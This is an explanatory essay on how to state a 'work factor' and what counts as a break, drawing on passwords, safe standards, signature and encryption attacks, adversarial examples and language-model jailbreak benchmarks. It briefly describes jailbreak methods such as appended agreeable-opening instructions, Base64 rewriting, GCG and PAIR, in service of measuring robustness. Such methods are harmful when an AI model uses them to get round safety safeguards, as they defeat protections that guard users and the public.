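# What counts as a break when stating the work factor of a classifier or language model

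## What a work factor says and why it needs a success event

A work factor is the effort an attacker needs to defeat a protective measure, counted in time, attempts, computation or money. The idea comes from physical security. Saltzer and Schroeder applied it to computing in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), as a rule that designers should compare the effort needed to get around a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker.

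Saltzer and Schroeder's example is a four-letter password, of which there are 26⁴ = 456,976. If someone typed one every five seconds at a terminal, trying them all would take about 26 days. A computer that tries a million a second would need less than half a second. They thought such a password might be enough against the typist but would be only a minor barrier to the computer.

But the figure of 456,976 is for guaranteed entry into one given account. If the password is random, half as many guesses give an even chance of entry. An attacker who will accept any account on the system has a different task, and so does one who needs all of them.

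Suppose a building holds ten safes. The first takes one hour to force, the second takes two, and so on up to ten hours for the tenth. A burglar who will settle for any safe, and knows which is weakest, needs one hour. One who wants the contents of the seventh safe needs seven hours, and one who wants to empty all ten needs 55. The locks are the same in each case, but "the work factor of the safes" is 1, 7 or 55 hours depending on what the burglar wants. The break event is the exact outcome that counts as the attacker's success.

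The European burglary standard for safes, EN 1143-1, defines two break events and sets a separate resistance requirement for each. Under the 2012 text, which Standards Malaysia's *Secure storage units* (2014) reproduces, a team of testers attacks a safe with tools. They gain partial access when a small rigid block fits through the hole they have made, for instance a round one 125 mm across. They gain complete access when a large block fits through (350 mm across, if round) or the door comes open or off. A grade III safe must score at least 80 "resistance units" for partial access and 120 for complete access. To calculate the score, testers multiply the minutes of tool use by a coefficient, which is higher for tools whose noise or smoke would give a burglar away, and add a fixed value for each tool that reflects how hard it is to obtain, carry and use.

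That edition also changed the event for one optional test. Safes sold as resistant to explosives must withstand a further tool attack after the blast. The figure for that attack used to refer to complete access, but since 2012 it has referred to partial access. The figures on old and new certificates therefore measure different things, even where they look alike. The current edition, BSI's *Secure storage units* (2019), still measures partial and complete access separately.

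With passwords that people choose for themselves, the gap between events becomes enormous. Bonneau, in *The science of guessing*, worked from counts of how often each password occurred among almost 70 million Yahoo users, without seeing the passwords. He used a measure called the α-work-factor, which has the break event built into its definition. Let p₁ be the share of users with the most common password, p₂ the share with the next most common, and so on. The α-work-factor is then the smallest number of guesses per account that breaks a share α of all accounts:

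μ(α) = min { j : p₁ + p₂ + … + pⱼ ≥ α }

Bonneau expressed his estimates in bits, as the length of a random key that would be equally hard to guess: 17.74 bits for a quarter of the accounts, 22.01 for half and 27.07 for three quarters. These correspond to roughly 55,000, 2.1 million and 106 million guesses per account. The higher figures depend more on a statistical model of rare passwords. The work factor for the same passwords therefore varies by a factor of nearly two thousand, depending on the share of accounts to be broken.

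These events fall in the middle of the range. At the low end, 1.08% of the Yahoo users shared the most common password, so an attacker who tries it on one account after another gets into an account after about 93 guesses on average. At the high end, Bonneau noted that over twenty users in a leaked set from the gaming site RockYou appeared to have random 128-bit strings as passwords. For an attacker who never gives up on an account, those passwords alone raise the average number of guesses per account in the set to at least 2¹⁰⁶.

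### The parts of a complete claim

A work factor claim needs five parts before anyone can check it or compare it with another: *an attacker with access A and resources R causes event E with probability p, using work W.* Access is what the attacker can see and interact with. Resources are the tools, skill and computing power the attacker has, and work is what the attack uses up.

The safe standard specifies most of this. Its testers have the manufacturer's drawings but may not pick the lock (A). They may choose tools from a fixed catalogue, and only two people may work on the safe at once (R). The success event is passing a block through a hole, and the work is measured in resistance units. The standard does not give a probability. It requires at least one attack per event and states that the results depend on the team's skill, so the figure of 80 units does not show how often another team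 would get through sooner.

Without R, the reader cannot tell whether the four-letter password holds for a month or for half a second. Leaving out E is worse, because the reader then cannot estimate the missing figures even roughly. Bonneau cites proofs that for any two shares of accounts, say a quarter and a half, one can construct a set of passwords in which breaking the larger share takes more work than breaking the smaller by as large a factor as one likes. A work factor for one event therefore does not limit how large the work factor for a harder event can be. If somebody reports "18 bits" without naming the share, the work needed to break half the accounts could be almost anything above that.

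The share hardly matters when every password is equally likely. An attacker then gains no efficiency by aiming at fewer accounts, and Bonneau's measures all give the same number of bits. He suggests that this is why cryptography, which mostly deals with random keys, has seldom needed them. The share matters more when some targets are much easier to break than others, as they are in language models. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, found that the computation needed to get harmful answers out of a single model varied by up to about five times between categories of harm.

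### Classifiers, language models and attack success rates

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, for example by labeling a photograph as a cat or a dog. An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has made or chosen so that the classifier gets it wrong, such as a photograph altered too slightly for a person to notice.

A language model produces text, so it has no fixed list of right and wrong labels. To stop it from giving harmful help, developers add safeguards: they train it to refuse certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor use and ban accounts. A jailbreak is an input, or a way of making inputs, that gets the model to give help these safeguards should block. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe a typical jailbreak as a transformation that turns a plain harmful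 request into a different prompt, for instance by appending an instruction to begin the answer with an agreeable phrase, or by rewriting the request in an encoding such as Base64.

Somebody or something then has to decide whether the attack worked. This judge may be a person, a program that searches for stock phrases of refusal, or another language model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the fraction of attempts or requests on which the judge counts the attack as successful. Attempts and requests are easy to confuse here. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, point out that the rate in common use is a share of requests, and that a request counts as broken if any one of up to K responses passes the judge. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability q, the chance of at least one success is

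1 − (1 − q)ᴷ

If each attempt succeeds with probability q = 1%, a run of 90 attempts succeeds about 60% of the time, even though the attack itself is no better. The choice of judge matters as much as the number of tries, since the same attacks scored 96.0% under one of Nguyen and colleagues' judges and 2.7% under another.

In the five-part claim, an attack success rate estimates p at a fixed budget. It is not a work factor, and two models with the same rate can take very different amounts of work to break. Ehghaghi and colleagues give the example of two models asked for a defamatory article, one of which complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. With ten attempts allowed, both have a success rate of 100%.

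Their remedy is to fix the success rate and report the work required, as Bonneau did for passwords. They count the average number of floating-point operations per request that an attack has used by the time it has succeeded on half the requests in a test set. Three attacks each had a 100% success rate against an open model with 8 billion parameters, tested before any further training. Reaching half the requests took 9.2 trillion operations per request with the most efficient attack and 59.3 trillion with the least efficient. The tests used small open models and allowed at most ten queries per request, so the absolute figures do not carry over to commercial systems, but the method would.

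Chouldechova and colleagues ask for something close to the five-part claim. They want every study to state its criteria for success, the range of harmful requests it covers, and the conditions under which the attacker works. They consider two success rates comparable only if both estimate the same kind of quantity and each study measures that quantity accurately. They liken a careless comparison of jailbreaks to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new drug with three-year survival under the old one.

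A good break event has to be checkable and has to be an outcome that somebody has reason to prevent. If a break were any answer containing the word "hibiscus", to use their example, judges would always agree on whether one had occurred, but it would have nothing to do with safety. For language models, the two requirements often conflict.

### Stronger and weaker events

Some events can be ordered by strength. Event E₁ is stronger than event E₂ if achieving E₁ always achieves E₂ too. Opening every safe in a building is stronger than opening safe number seven, which is stronger than opening at least one safe. In cryptography, recovering a cipher's key is normally stronger than telling its output from random data.

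The ordering rule is that, for the same access, resources and probability, the minimum work needed to bring about the weaker event E₂ is no more than the minimum needed for the stronger event E₁. This is because the method that brings about E₁ with the least work also brings about E₂ at least as often.

"No more" allows for equality. In the safe standard, the lowest grade requires 30 units for both partial and complete access, while the highest grade for ordinary safes requires 900 for partial access and 1,350 for complete access. Bonneau's figures likewise never fall as the share of accounts rises.

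Under this rule, if the weaker event is known to take a lot of work, the stronger one takes at least as much. If someone demonstrates a way to reach the stronger event with little work, the weaker one also takes little work. But an attack that reaches the weaker event with little work leaves open how much work the stronger one takes, and much of the argument over jailbreaks is about that question.

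The rule concerns the best possible attacker, but published figures usually come from whichever attack the researchers ran. Such a figure is only an upper bound on the best attacker's work, so the figure for a weaker success event can exceed the figure for a stronger one. In Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests on the small model Qwen3-4B, an attack called GCG never succeeded on half the requests within ten queries, so they record the work required as infinite. GCG appends a string of characters to the prompt and adjusts it piece by piece. PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the prompt, succeeded on half the requests after 31.3 trillion operations and on 98% by the tenth query. Someone who measured the work for half the requests with GCG and for 98% with PAIR would conclude that breaking half was out of reach but breaking 98% was feasible.

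Password research had the same trouble. Bonneau describes two studies of the same stolen passwords, the later of which was about a hundred times more efficient simply because it used a better word list. He could avoid the problem by computing the best order of guesses directly from the password counts. Saltzer and Schroeder had already warned that many mechanisms allow no such calculation, because attackers defeat them by finding mistakes in how they were built, and nobody can reliably predict how long that will take. The same is true of language models, since no one has a list of all jailbreaks sorted by how much work each takes.

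The rule also does not apply when neither event implies the other. In the building with ten safes, opening any two takes three hours, which is less than opening number seven and more than opening number two. The events themselves do not determine which takes less time. Their names can also mislead. For a safe built into a wall, the European standard counts pulling the whole safe out as complete access. A thief who does that has made no hole for the small block to pass through, so this form of "complete" access does not include partial access.

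Five break events come up most often in claims about classifiers and language models:

- **One misclassified input:** the attacker makes a classifier give the wrong label to a single input.
- **A fixed fraction of inputs:** the attacker causes errors on a stated share of a set of inputs.
- **One harmful answer:** a language model gives a single answer that the judge counts as harmful.
- **A universal jailbreak:** one reusable jailbreak works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, with a threshold that each study sets for itself.
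- **Reliable harmful uplift:** a person can dependably do more harm with the model than without it.

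## Distinguishing, forgery and key recovery in cryptography

In the early years of public-key cryptography, people often called a scheme "secure" without saying which attacks it withstood, and sometimes somebody then broke it with an attack its designers had not considered. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988) made this complaint about digital signatures in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, and listed separately what an attacker might achieve and what access the attacker might have.

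### Four ways to break a signature scheme

A digital signature is a number that accompanies a message and shows who issued it. The signer makes signatures with a secret key and publishes a matching public key, with which anyone can check them. Goldwasser and colleagues rank four break events from strongest to weakest:

| Break event | What the attacker must output |
|---|---|
| Total break | The signer's secret key information |
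| Universal forgery | An efficient procedure that signs any message as the signer would, with or without the secret key itself |
| Selective forgery | A valid signature on one particular message, which the attacker picked beforehand |
| Existential forgery | A valid signature on at least one message, whose content the attacker need not control |

A forged signature must always be new, so an attacker who gets the signer to sign a message and then shows the result to others has not forged anything. In an existential forgery the message may be gibberish, which Goldwasser and colleagues concede may be only "a minor nuisance" to the signer.

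The simplest form of the RSA signature scheme shows how the two weakest events differ. Its public key consists of two numbers, N and e, and x is a valid signature on the message M if xᵉ leaves the remainder M when divided by N. With N = 33 and e = 3 (a real N has hundreds of digits), an attacker can pick the signature 5 first and then compute the message it signs. 5³ = 125, which leaves the remainder 26 when divided by 33, so 5 is a valid signature on the message 26. This is an existential forgery because the attacker did not choose the message.

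Suppose the attacker wants a signature on 14 instead, and the signer will sign other messages on request. The attacker asks for signatures on 2 and 7, which are 29 and 28. Their product is 812, which leaves remainder 20, and 20³ = 8,000 leaves remainder 14. So 20 is a valid signature on 14, which the signer never signed. This works because the signature of a product is the product of the signatures. Bellare and Rogaway, in *Digital signatures*, give both attacks in general form and conclude that the simple scheme is totally insecure, although neither attack reveals the secret key.

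A signature scheme can therefore be insecure even if a proof rules out a total break. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a scheme by Ong, Schnorr and Shamir for which a total break was provably as hard as factoring large numbers. Pollard then found a way to forge a signature on any given message from the public key alone. This made the scheme useless without contradicting the proof, because the forgery didn't require the secret key.

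The attacker's access matters as much as what the attacker achieves. Access ranges from knowing only the public key to being able to have any message signed, choosing each one after seeing the earlier signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues call the most powerful case an adaptive chosen-message attack. They consider it a natural threat because a notary public has to sign more or less whatever people bring in.

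Rabin's signature scheme shows how much an attacker's access can matter. The public key is the product n of two secret primes, and a signature on M is a square root of M modulo n (a number whose square leaves the remainder M when divided by n). For an attacker who has seen only signatures on messages that other people chose, selective forgery is as hard as factoring n. But an attacker who chooses the messages can achieve a total break. With n = 77, the attacker squares 10, gets the remainder 23, and asks for a signature on 23. The square roots of 23 modulo 77 are 10, 32, 45 and 67. If the signer returns 45, the attacker adds 10 to get 55, and the largest common factor of 55 and 77 is 11, one of the secret primes. The answer 32 reveals the other prime, 7, in the same way. The answers 10 and 67 reveal neither prime, so each request works half the time.

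Goldwasser and colleagues also count attacks that rarely succeed. An attack counts if its chance of success is at least one over some polynomial in k, where k sets the length of the keys. If the polynomial is k³, for instance, an attack at k = 1,000 needs to work only once in a billion attempts. Strictly, the condition describes how the chance of success shrinks as k grows, so it can't be applied to a single key length.

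Bellare and Rogaway's version does apply to individual key lengths. The attacker receives the public key, may obtain up to q signatures on messages of its choice, and must then output a message and a signature. The attacker succeeds if the signature is valid and the message was not among those requested. Bellare and Rogaway then take the highest success probability that any attacker could reach within fixed limits on running time, q and the total length of the messages. This definition covers all five parts of a work factor claim.

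Some applications need protection against an even weaker event. The cryptography blog post *EUF-CMA and SUF-CMA* describes a stricter game in which the attacker also wins by producing a new signature on a message that the signer has already signed. Such a signature can do harm even though the signer approved the message. Attackers can alter signatures in this way under ECDSA, the signature scheme used in Bitcoin, and according to the post, this has caused many of Bitcoin's problems.

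### The distinguishing game and advantage

Encryption hides a message, so the obvious break events are recovering the key and reading the message. Cryptographers usually work with a weaker event, which is telling which of two messages the sender encrypted. In lecture slides, Bellare presents this as a game, which one can play as follows:

1. A referee draws a random key and tosses a fair coin to choose "left" or "right", keeping both secret.
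2. The attacker submits two messages of equal length, one as the left message and one as the right.
3. The referee encrypts the message on the chosen side and returns the result, the ciphertext.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 as often as the budget allows, and may choose each pair after seeing the earlier ciphertexts. The referee keeps to the same side throughout.
5. The attacker says "left" or "right".

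The two messages must have equal length because encryption does not hide how long a message is.

Suppose a scheme always turns the same message into the same ciphertext. The attacker first submits "attack" on both sides, then "attack" on the left and "defend" on the right. If the two ciphertexts match, the referee is encrypting the left side. If they differ, the referee is encrypting the right side. The attacker always wins with two requests, without learning anything about the key. On a real channel, an eavesdropper could use the same weakness to tell when the sender repeated a message. Bellare and Rogaway therefore say that a secure encryption scheme must either use randomness or maintain a changing state, such as a counter.

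Advantage measures how far an attacker's success exceeds what is possible without the attack. For this game, Bellare defines it as

advantage = Pr[attacker says "right" when the side is right] − Pr[attacker says "right" when the side is left]

An attacker who ignores the ciphertexts and tosses a coin says "right" half the time in both cases, and so has an advantage of zero. Since the referee also tosses a fair coin, the attacker's success rate is

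½ + advantage / 2

A success rate of 50% therefore gives an advantage of 0, a rate of 75% gives 0.5, and a rate of 100% gives 1. An attacker who is right only 40% of the time has an advantage of −0.2, and could turn it into +0.2 by reversing every answer.

A random guess is almost never a valid signature, so Bellare and Rogaway define a forger's advantage as the probability of success. Forging a signature once in a hundred attempts is therefore serious, even though winning the distinguishing game fifty times in a hundred is no better than guessing. Some formulas combine effort and advantage into a single number of "bits of security", but anyone reporting that number still has to state which event counts as a break.

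An attacker who achieves a stronger break can also win the distinguishing game with the same access. An attacker who recovers the key can decrypt the ciphertexts and see which side they came from. An attacker who can learn one fact about a message, such as whether it mentions a certain name, can submit one message that does and one that does not, then tell which one was encrypted. If no feasible attacker can win the game, none can do any of these things. Bellare calls this kind of security the "master property" of encryption.

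### One cipher, three work factors

Triple DES is a block cipher. Under a given key, it turns each 64-bit block into a 64-bit block, and it never turns two different blocks into the same one. To encrypt a long message, the sender needs a mode of operation, which is a rule for applying the cipher block by block. In counter mode, the sender encrypts successive values of a counter and XORs each result with one block of the message. XOR gives 1 wherever two bits differ and 0 elsewhere.

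Bhargavan and Leurent (2016), in *On the Practical (In-)Security of 64-bit Block Ciphers*, explain how an attacker can tell this output from random data. If all the message blocks are the same, no two ciphertext blocks are ever equal, because the encrypted counter values never repeat. Random blocks do sometimes repeat. Among D random blocks of n bits, the chance of at least one repeat is about

1 − e^(−D² / 2ⁿ⁺¹)

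With n = 64 and D = 2³², this comes to about 0.39. In the distinguishing game, the attacker submits 2³² identical blocks as the left message and 2³² random blocks as the right one, and guesses "right" if any ciphertext block repeats. A repeat never occurs when the left message is encrypted and occurs 39% of the time when the right one is, so the advantage is 0.39 and the success rate is about 70%. The attack uses 32 GiB of data, which a fast connection can carry in less than an hour. Doubling the data raises the advantage to about 0.86, and halving it lowers the advantage to about 0.12.

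Recovering the key is far harder. In their talk slides, Bhargavan and Leurent put the work at 2¹¹² steps, which would take a machine performing a trillion steps a second about 160 trillion years.

Between these two events lies one that matters to ordinary users. When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a secret that the browser sends back with every request. Anyone who steals the cookie can use the account. Bhargavan and Leurent showed how to steal one from a connection that uses triple DES in another common mode, CBC. In this mode the sender XORs each message block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it:

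cᵢ = E(mᵢ ⊕ cᵢ₋₁)

If two ciphertext blocks cᵢ and cⱼ are equal, the inputs to the cipher were equal too, and so

mᵢ ⊕ mⱼ = cᵢ₋₁ ⊕ cⱼ₋₁

The attacker has seen everything on the right-hand side. If mⱼ is a predictable part of a request and mᵢ is part of the cookie, one more XOR reveals that part of the cookie.

To produce enough repeats, the attacker runs a script in the victim's browser that sends the same kind of request over and over. The cookie fills only two of roughly 512 blocks in each request, so most repeats are useless and the attacker needs a few hundred of them. Bhargavan and Leurent estimated this would take 785 GB of traffic and 38 hours. *Sweet32* (2016), the website for the attack, reports a run that recovered a cookie after 610 GB and 30.5 hours.

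| Event | Approximate work |
|---|---|
| Tell counter-mode output from random data, with advantage 0.39 | 2³² blocks of data (32 GiB) |
| Recover a session cookie sent in CBC mode | 2³⁶·⁶ blocks of data (785 GB) |
| Recover the key | 2¹¹² steps of computation |

The first two figures measure data and the third measures computation, so the ratios between them are only rough. Still, stealing the cookie takes only about 24 times as much data as the distinguishing attack, which looks harmless by comparison. The key-recovery figure does not show how easy the theft is, because the thief never learns the key.

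Practitioners had known about repeated blocks for years but dismissed the problem because an attacker needed to know part of the message and would learn only a few bits from each gigabyte. Bhargavan and Leurent also quote a statement in an ISO standard that it is safe to encrypt up to 2ⁿᐟ² blocks under one key, although the chance of a repeat at that point is about 0.39.

For the newer cipher AES, the key-recovery figure is the misleading one. Trying every key of AES-128 takes 2¹²⁸ attempts. *Biclique Cryptanalysis of the Full AES* (Bogdanov, Khovratovich and Rechberger, 2011) presented the first attack on the full cipher to beat exhaustive search, recovering the key with a computational effort of 2¹²⁶·¹. Cryptographers call any such attack a break, however small the improvement.

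Key recovery is the strongest of these events, but this attack is only about 3.7 times faster than exhaustive search. At a trillion keys a second, exhaustive search would take about 11 billion billion years, and the new attack would cut this to about 3 billion billion. Bogdanov and colleagues stated that their work did not threaten the practical use of AES. A claim of key recovery or a figure such as 2³² blocks therefore means little unless the report gives both the event and the work.

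### Why designers rule out the weakest event

Cryptographers require both gibberish forgeries and distinguishing attacks to be infeasible, even if such forgeries are only a minor nuisance and a distinguishing attack reveals no message. Their reasons may or may not carry over to learned systems.

One reason is that designers do not know how people will use a scheme. Whether an existential forgery does harm depends on what the messages look like. A random string will not pass for a contract in English, but it will pass for a random number or a cryptographic key. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that a scheme can be existentially forgeable in general but still safe if only a small share of strings count as messages. They proved their own scheme secure whatever the messages were, so that users would not have to check. Bellare and Rogaway similarly argue that designers need properties sufficient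 to stop every attack, including those nobody has thought of yet, rather than defenses that block only the known ones.

Weak breaks have also developed into harmful ones, and the best-known case is the hash function MD5. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, 128 bits long for MD5, and signers usually sign the fingerprint instead of the file. A collision is a pair of different files with the same fingerprint. If one file is harmless and the other harmful, an attacker can get the harmless one signed and attach the signature to the harmful one, where it is also valid.

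Finding a collision is a weaker break than finding a second preimage, which is a different file with the same hash as one somebody else has already chosen. For a 128-bit hash, brute force takes about 2⁶⁴ computations to find a collision and about 2¹²⁸ to find a second preimage.

Wang and Yu presented a collision for MD5 in 2004. The two files could differ only in a stretch of random-looking data, and everything before and after it had to be identical. Fillinger and Stevens, in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware*, write that this restriction meant no convincing threat followed at first.

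*MD5 considered harmful today* (Sotirov, Stevens and colleagues, 2008) traces how researchers got around this limitation using certificates, the signed files that tell a browser which public key belongs to which website. In 2005 Lenstra, de Weger and Wang built two certificates with the same fingerprint by hiding the random-looking data in the public keys, which look random anyway. Both certificates still had to name the same owner, so they were of little use to a criminal. In 2007 Stevens found a way to make collisions between files with different beginnings, which allowed the owners' names to differ.

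An attacker also had to predict the certificate's serial number and period of validity before computing the collision, because the company that issues the certificate, called a certificate authority, fills in both. Sotirov and colleagues found an authority that still used MD5, numbered its certificates in sequence, and issued each one exactly six seconds after the customer's final click. They needed three days to compute a collision, and the authority normally issued between 800 and 1,000 certificates in that time. So they aimed for a serial number about 1,000 ahead and bought certificates themselves to bring the count up to that number in time.

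The authority signed the harmless half of their pair, an ordinary website certificate. They copied the signature to the other half, which made its holder a certificate authority, and it was valid there too. They announced the forgery in December 2008. They could have used it to impersonate any secure website to all the common browsers, but as a precaution they had given it an expiry date in the past.

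In May 2012 researchers discovered Flame, spying software aimed mainly at the Middle East. Its makers had used an MD5 collision to get a certificate that let them sign software as if it came from Microsoft, and Flame spread between computers disguised as a Windows update. Fillinger and Stevens reconstructed the attack from the one certificate that survived. The collision took about 2⁴⁹·³ runs of MD5's core function, or around 40,000 hours on one processor core.

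Neither forgery required a second preimage, because the attackers wrote both files. Anyone who had judged MD5 only by the difficulty of finding second preimages would have missed the danger. The 2008 attack also supports the point about unknown uses, since it depended on predictable serial numbers and on a field where random-looking data raised no suspicion. MD5's designer could hardly have foreseen either in 1991.

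Bhargavan and Leurent find the same pattern in TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. They list nine attacks and say each exploited a weakness that cryptographers had known about for years or even decades. But the list includes only weaknesses that led to practical attacks, so it does not show how often known weaknesses do so.

Some distinguishing attacks have never led to a practical attack. The one on triple DES also works on AES, and the same formula gives the amount of data it needs. But AES blocks are 128 bits long, so the attack takes 2⁶⁴ blocks, or 256 EiB, which is about sixteen times Bhargavan and Leurent's estimate of all the data Google stored. Nobody has built a practical attack on AES from it.

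*Related-key Cryptanalysis of the Full AES-192 and AES-256* (Biryukov and Khovratovich, 2009) gives another example, an attack that recovers an AES-256 key with 2⁹⁹·⁵ units of time and data, a tiny fraction of the 2²⁵⁶ attempts in an exhaustive search. However, the attacker must see data encrypted under several secret keys that are related in a known way, and well-designed systems choose their keys independently. The data required would also equal about 12 billion years of Internet traffic at the 2016 rate. The attack achieves full key recovery, so the break is weak only because of the access, time and data it needs. It has not led to a practical attack on AES, and Bhargavan and Leurent still marked the cipher as sound in their 2016 slides.

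So a weak break may stay harmless permanently, but designers cannot reliably tell in advance which ones will. Ruling them all out makes sense if the drawbacks are small. Cryptographers long believed that this was impossible for signatures. A proof that forgery is as hard as factoring normally gives a method for factoring the signer's number with the help of a forger. But an attacker who can request signatures could use the signer in place of the forger and factor the number by the same method, much as requests for square roots break Rabin's scheme.

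In *A "Paradoxical" Solution to the Signature Problem*, the 1984 conference version of their paper, Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest found a way around this. Each signer publishes a random starting value along with the public key, and every signature depends on it. The factoring method in the proof needs forgeries for starting values that it chooses, while the real signer signs only with the published one, so the signer's signatures don't help with factoring. By 1988 they described their scheme as reasonably fast, with compact signatures, and had proved that even existential forgery was infeasible if factoring was.

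For encryption, moving from triple DES to AES was enough to make the distinguishing attack impractical, and by 2016 most browsers and servers already preferred AES. Changing the key often enough also worked for systems that had to keep an old cipher. With 64-bit blocks and a new key every 2¹⁶ blocks, the chance of a repeat under any one key is about 2⁻³².

Waiting for a weak break to become dangerous can be riskier than replacing the algorithm early. Fillinger and Stevens observe that a replacement rushed through after a practical attack appears tends to succeed less well than one made as a precaution. Microsoft had been moving its new signatures away from MD5 since at least 2008, but it overlooked a licensing service that still used MD5, and Flame's makers got their certificate through that service.

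## One misclassified input and a fixed fraction of inputs

For a classifier, the nearest equivalent of an existential forgery is one wrong label on any input the attacker chooses. Researchers often count a single wrong label as a break, but they do not always mean the same event. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) distinguish these events by label and by input.

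An untargeted attack on a picture of a cat succeeds if the classifier gives it any label other than "cat", while a targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives it a particular wrong label, such as "dog". The attacker may choose the input or may have to start from one that somebody else supplies. A spammer who wants to get any advertisement through a filter has an easier task than one who has to deliver a particular message.

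Combining the two distinctions gives four events. The examples all come from Gilmer and colleagues:

| | Any wrong label | A particular wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker chooses the input** | A banned group gets any one of its members, in any disguise, past a face-recognition camera | A thief unlocks a stolen phone by passing as its owner |
| **Attacker starts from a given input** | A pirate streams a particular boxing match past a copyright filter | A forger makes a cash machine read a higher amount on a particular check |

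Gilmer and colleagues doubt that the forger is a realistic threat, because a bank teller who compares the picture of the check with the amount paid would reverse the payment.

By the ordering rule, the least work needed to break any one classifier never falls as one moves right or down in the table. A particular wrong label is still a wrong label, and an attacker who can break a given input could also have chosen it. Published results sometimes show the opposite, for instance when a classifier keeps a higher accuracy against untargeted attacks than against targeted ones. Gilmer and colleagues call this "hardness inversion" and take it as a sign of an incomplete evaluation, since the attack program may have got stuck. A claim about any of the four events must also state how much the attacker may change the input.

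### Ordinary errors as a free break

Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of ordinary photographs. An attacker who may choose the input can show it unaltered photographs until it gets one wrong. This takes 20 photographs on average, and the chance of at least one error in 100 photographs is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If the attacker has a copy of the classifier and a set of labeled test images, they can search offline and send only one image to the system under attack. The attacker doesn't have to construct anything, so the work factor for finding one misclassified input is practically zero.

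Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack. Every defense they surveyed was vulnerable to it, because each made some errors on ordinary test images. Many had increased resistance to small alterations but also raised that error rate, which made the attack easier.

If the attacker has to use a given photograph, the same trick works for only 5% of photographs, and the other 95% take work. A claim about given inputs can subtract that 5%, much as advantage subtracts the success rate of guessing.

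Lowering the error rate may not do much to stop an attacker. Gilmer and colleagues describe earlier work in which an attacker could reliably find errors in a model that was wrong on fewer than one in 100 million ordinary inputs. Random search would have needed over 100 million tries on average, so the attacker's method was far more efficient. That experiment used artificial data, but Gilmer and colleagues also collected everyday examples that people had posted of fooling "Not Hotdog", a phone app that decides whether a photograph shows a hot dog. Some were plain photographs of a granola bar or a traffic cone, and one showed a dachshund in a hot dog costume. The people who took them presumably had no special knowledge of machine learning.

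Whether one such error is worth preventing depends on the system around the classifier. A common example in papers on adversarial examples is a stop sign altered slightly so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that knocking the sign over is easier and always works. Signs also blow over in the wind, and no detector is perfect, so even without an attacker, the car's designers have to expect it to miss some stop signs and make it safe when it does.

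Ian Goodfellow, one of the paper's authors, disagrees with his co-authors' argument in the main text that a classifier which makes ordinary errors on more of its possible inputs can only be easier to attack. He thinks the amount of input space misclassified is usually irrelevant, and that security depends more on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. His example is FGSM, which alters an image in a single step using the classifier's gradients. The images it produces are such a small fraction of all possible images that random search would have no chance of finding one, yet most undefended classifiers misclassify them.

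Goodfellow would choose between classifiers by estimating how often an attacker is present. In his evaluation with Kannan and Kurakin, one model trained to resist attacks was worth using only if attackers supplied the input at least 7.1% of the time, and another was never the best choice. This approach weights errors by how often they will occur, so a single error doesn't count as a break.

### A contest that one mistake would decide

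*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which one mistake would break a defense, with rules written so that ordinary errors would not decide it. Each defender submits a program that labels an image "bird" or "bicycle", or abstains. Attackers get the complete program and may submit any image. They break the defense if the program labels as "bird" an image that every human judge considers an obvious bicycle, or vice versa.

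Defenders may abstain as often as they like on attackers' images, but on a private set of ordinary images they may abstain on at most a fifth and must label all the rest correctly. A classifier with a 5% error rate would therefore fail this entry test unless it abstained on every image it would otherwise get wrong. The first defense to survive 90 days would win half the prize money.

These rules define the event clearly but leave the work vague. Each team could submit only ten images a day, because people had to judge them, but it could test any number on its own computers beforehand. A defense that survived would have shown only that no participant found a mistake in 90 days. How much effort went into the search would have depended on the prize and on who heard about the contest.

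The main contest had not begun by the last update of its project page, *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*. The organizers first ran a warm-up with fixed attacks. They scored each model by the share of images it labeled correctly when it could abstain on a fifth of them. An undefended network scored 100% on clean images and 1.6% under one of the attacks. A defense from January 2019 scored between 95% and 100% on every test, but under the main contest's rule any score below 100% would mean a broken defense.

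In December 2019, Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted a defense that scored 100% throughout. The organizers were still checking it in April 2020. The project was last changed in September 2020, according to the software index Ecosyste.ms.

Another 2018 contest penalized abstaining. Under the rules of AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)*, an attack succeeded if the model failed to classify a valid image. A model that abstains on every doubtful image might be unbreakable under Brown and colleagues' rules but would do badly under these.

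### Breaking a fraction of the inputs

Most research on adversarial examples measures the fraction of inputs that a classifier gets wrong after an attacker has altered them. The attacker receives ordinary inputs at random and may alter each one within some limit. To turn this fraction into a work factor, researchers have to record how much work it takes to make the classifier get each input wrong.

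Let cᵢ be the number of queries an attack spends on input i before the classifier gets it wrong. If the classifier is already wrong about the unaltered input, cᵢ = 0, and if the attack never succeeds, cᵢ = ∞. The budget per input needed to break a share α of the inputs is

b(α) = min { b : the share of inputs with cᵢ ≤ b is at least α }

The budget b(α) is the α-quantile of the work needed to break each input, so b(0.5) is the median. It has the same form as the α-work-factor for passwords, with inputs in place of accounts. An attacker with this budget has a chance of at least α of breaking one input drawn at random from the set.

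In an invented example with ten inputs, an attack needs 0, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200, 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries to get nine of them misclassified, and it never succeeds on the tenth.

| Event | Budget per input | Total if the attacker knows which inputs are easy | Total if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Half the inputs | 100 | 180 | 680 |
| 80% of the inputs | 2,000 | 2,880 | 6,880 |
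| 90% of the inputs | 10,000 | 12,880 | 22,880 |
| All ten inputs | impossible | impossible | impossible |

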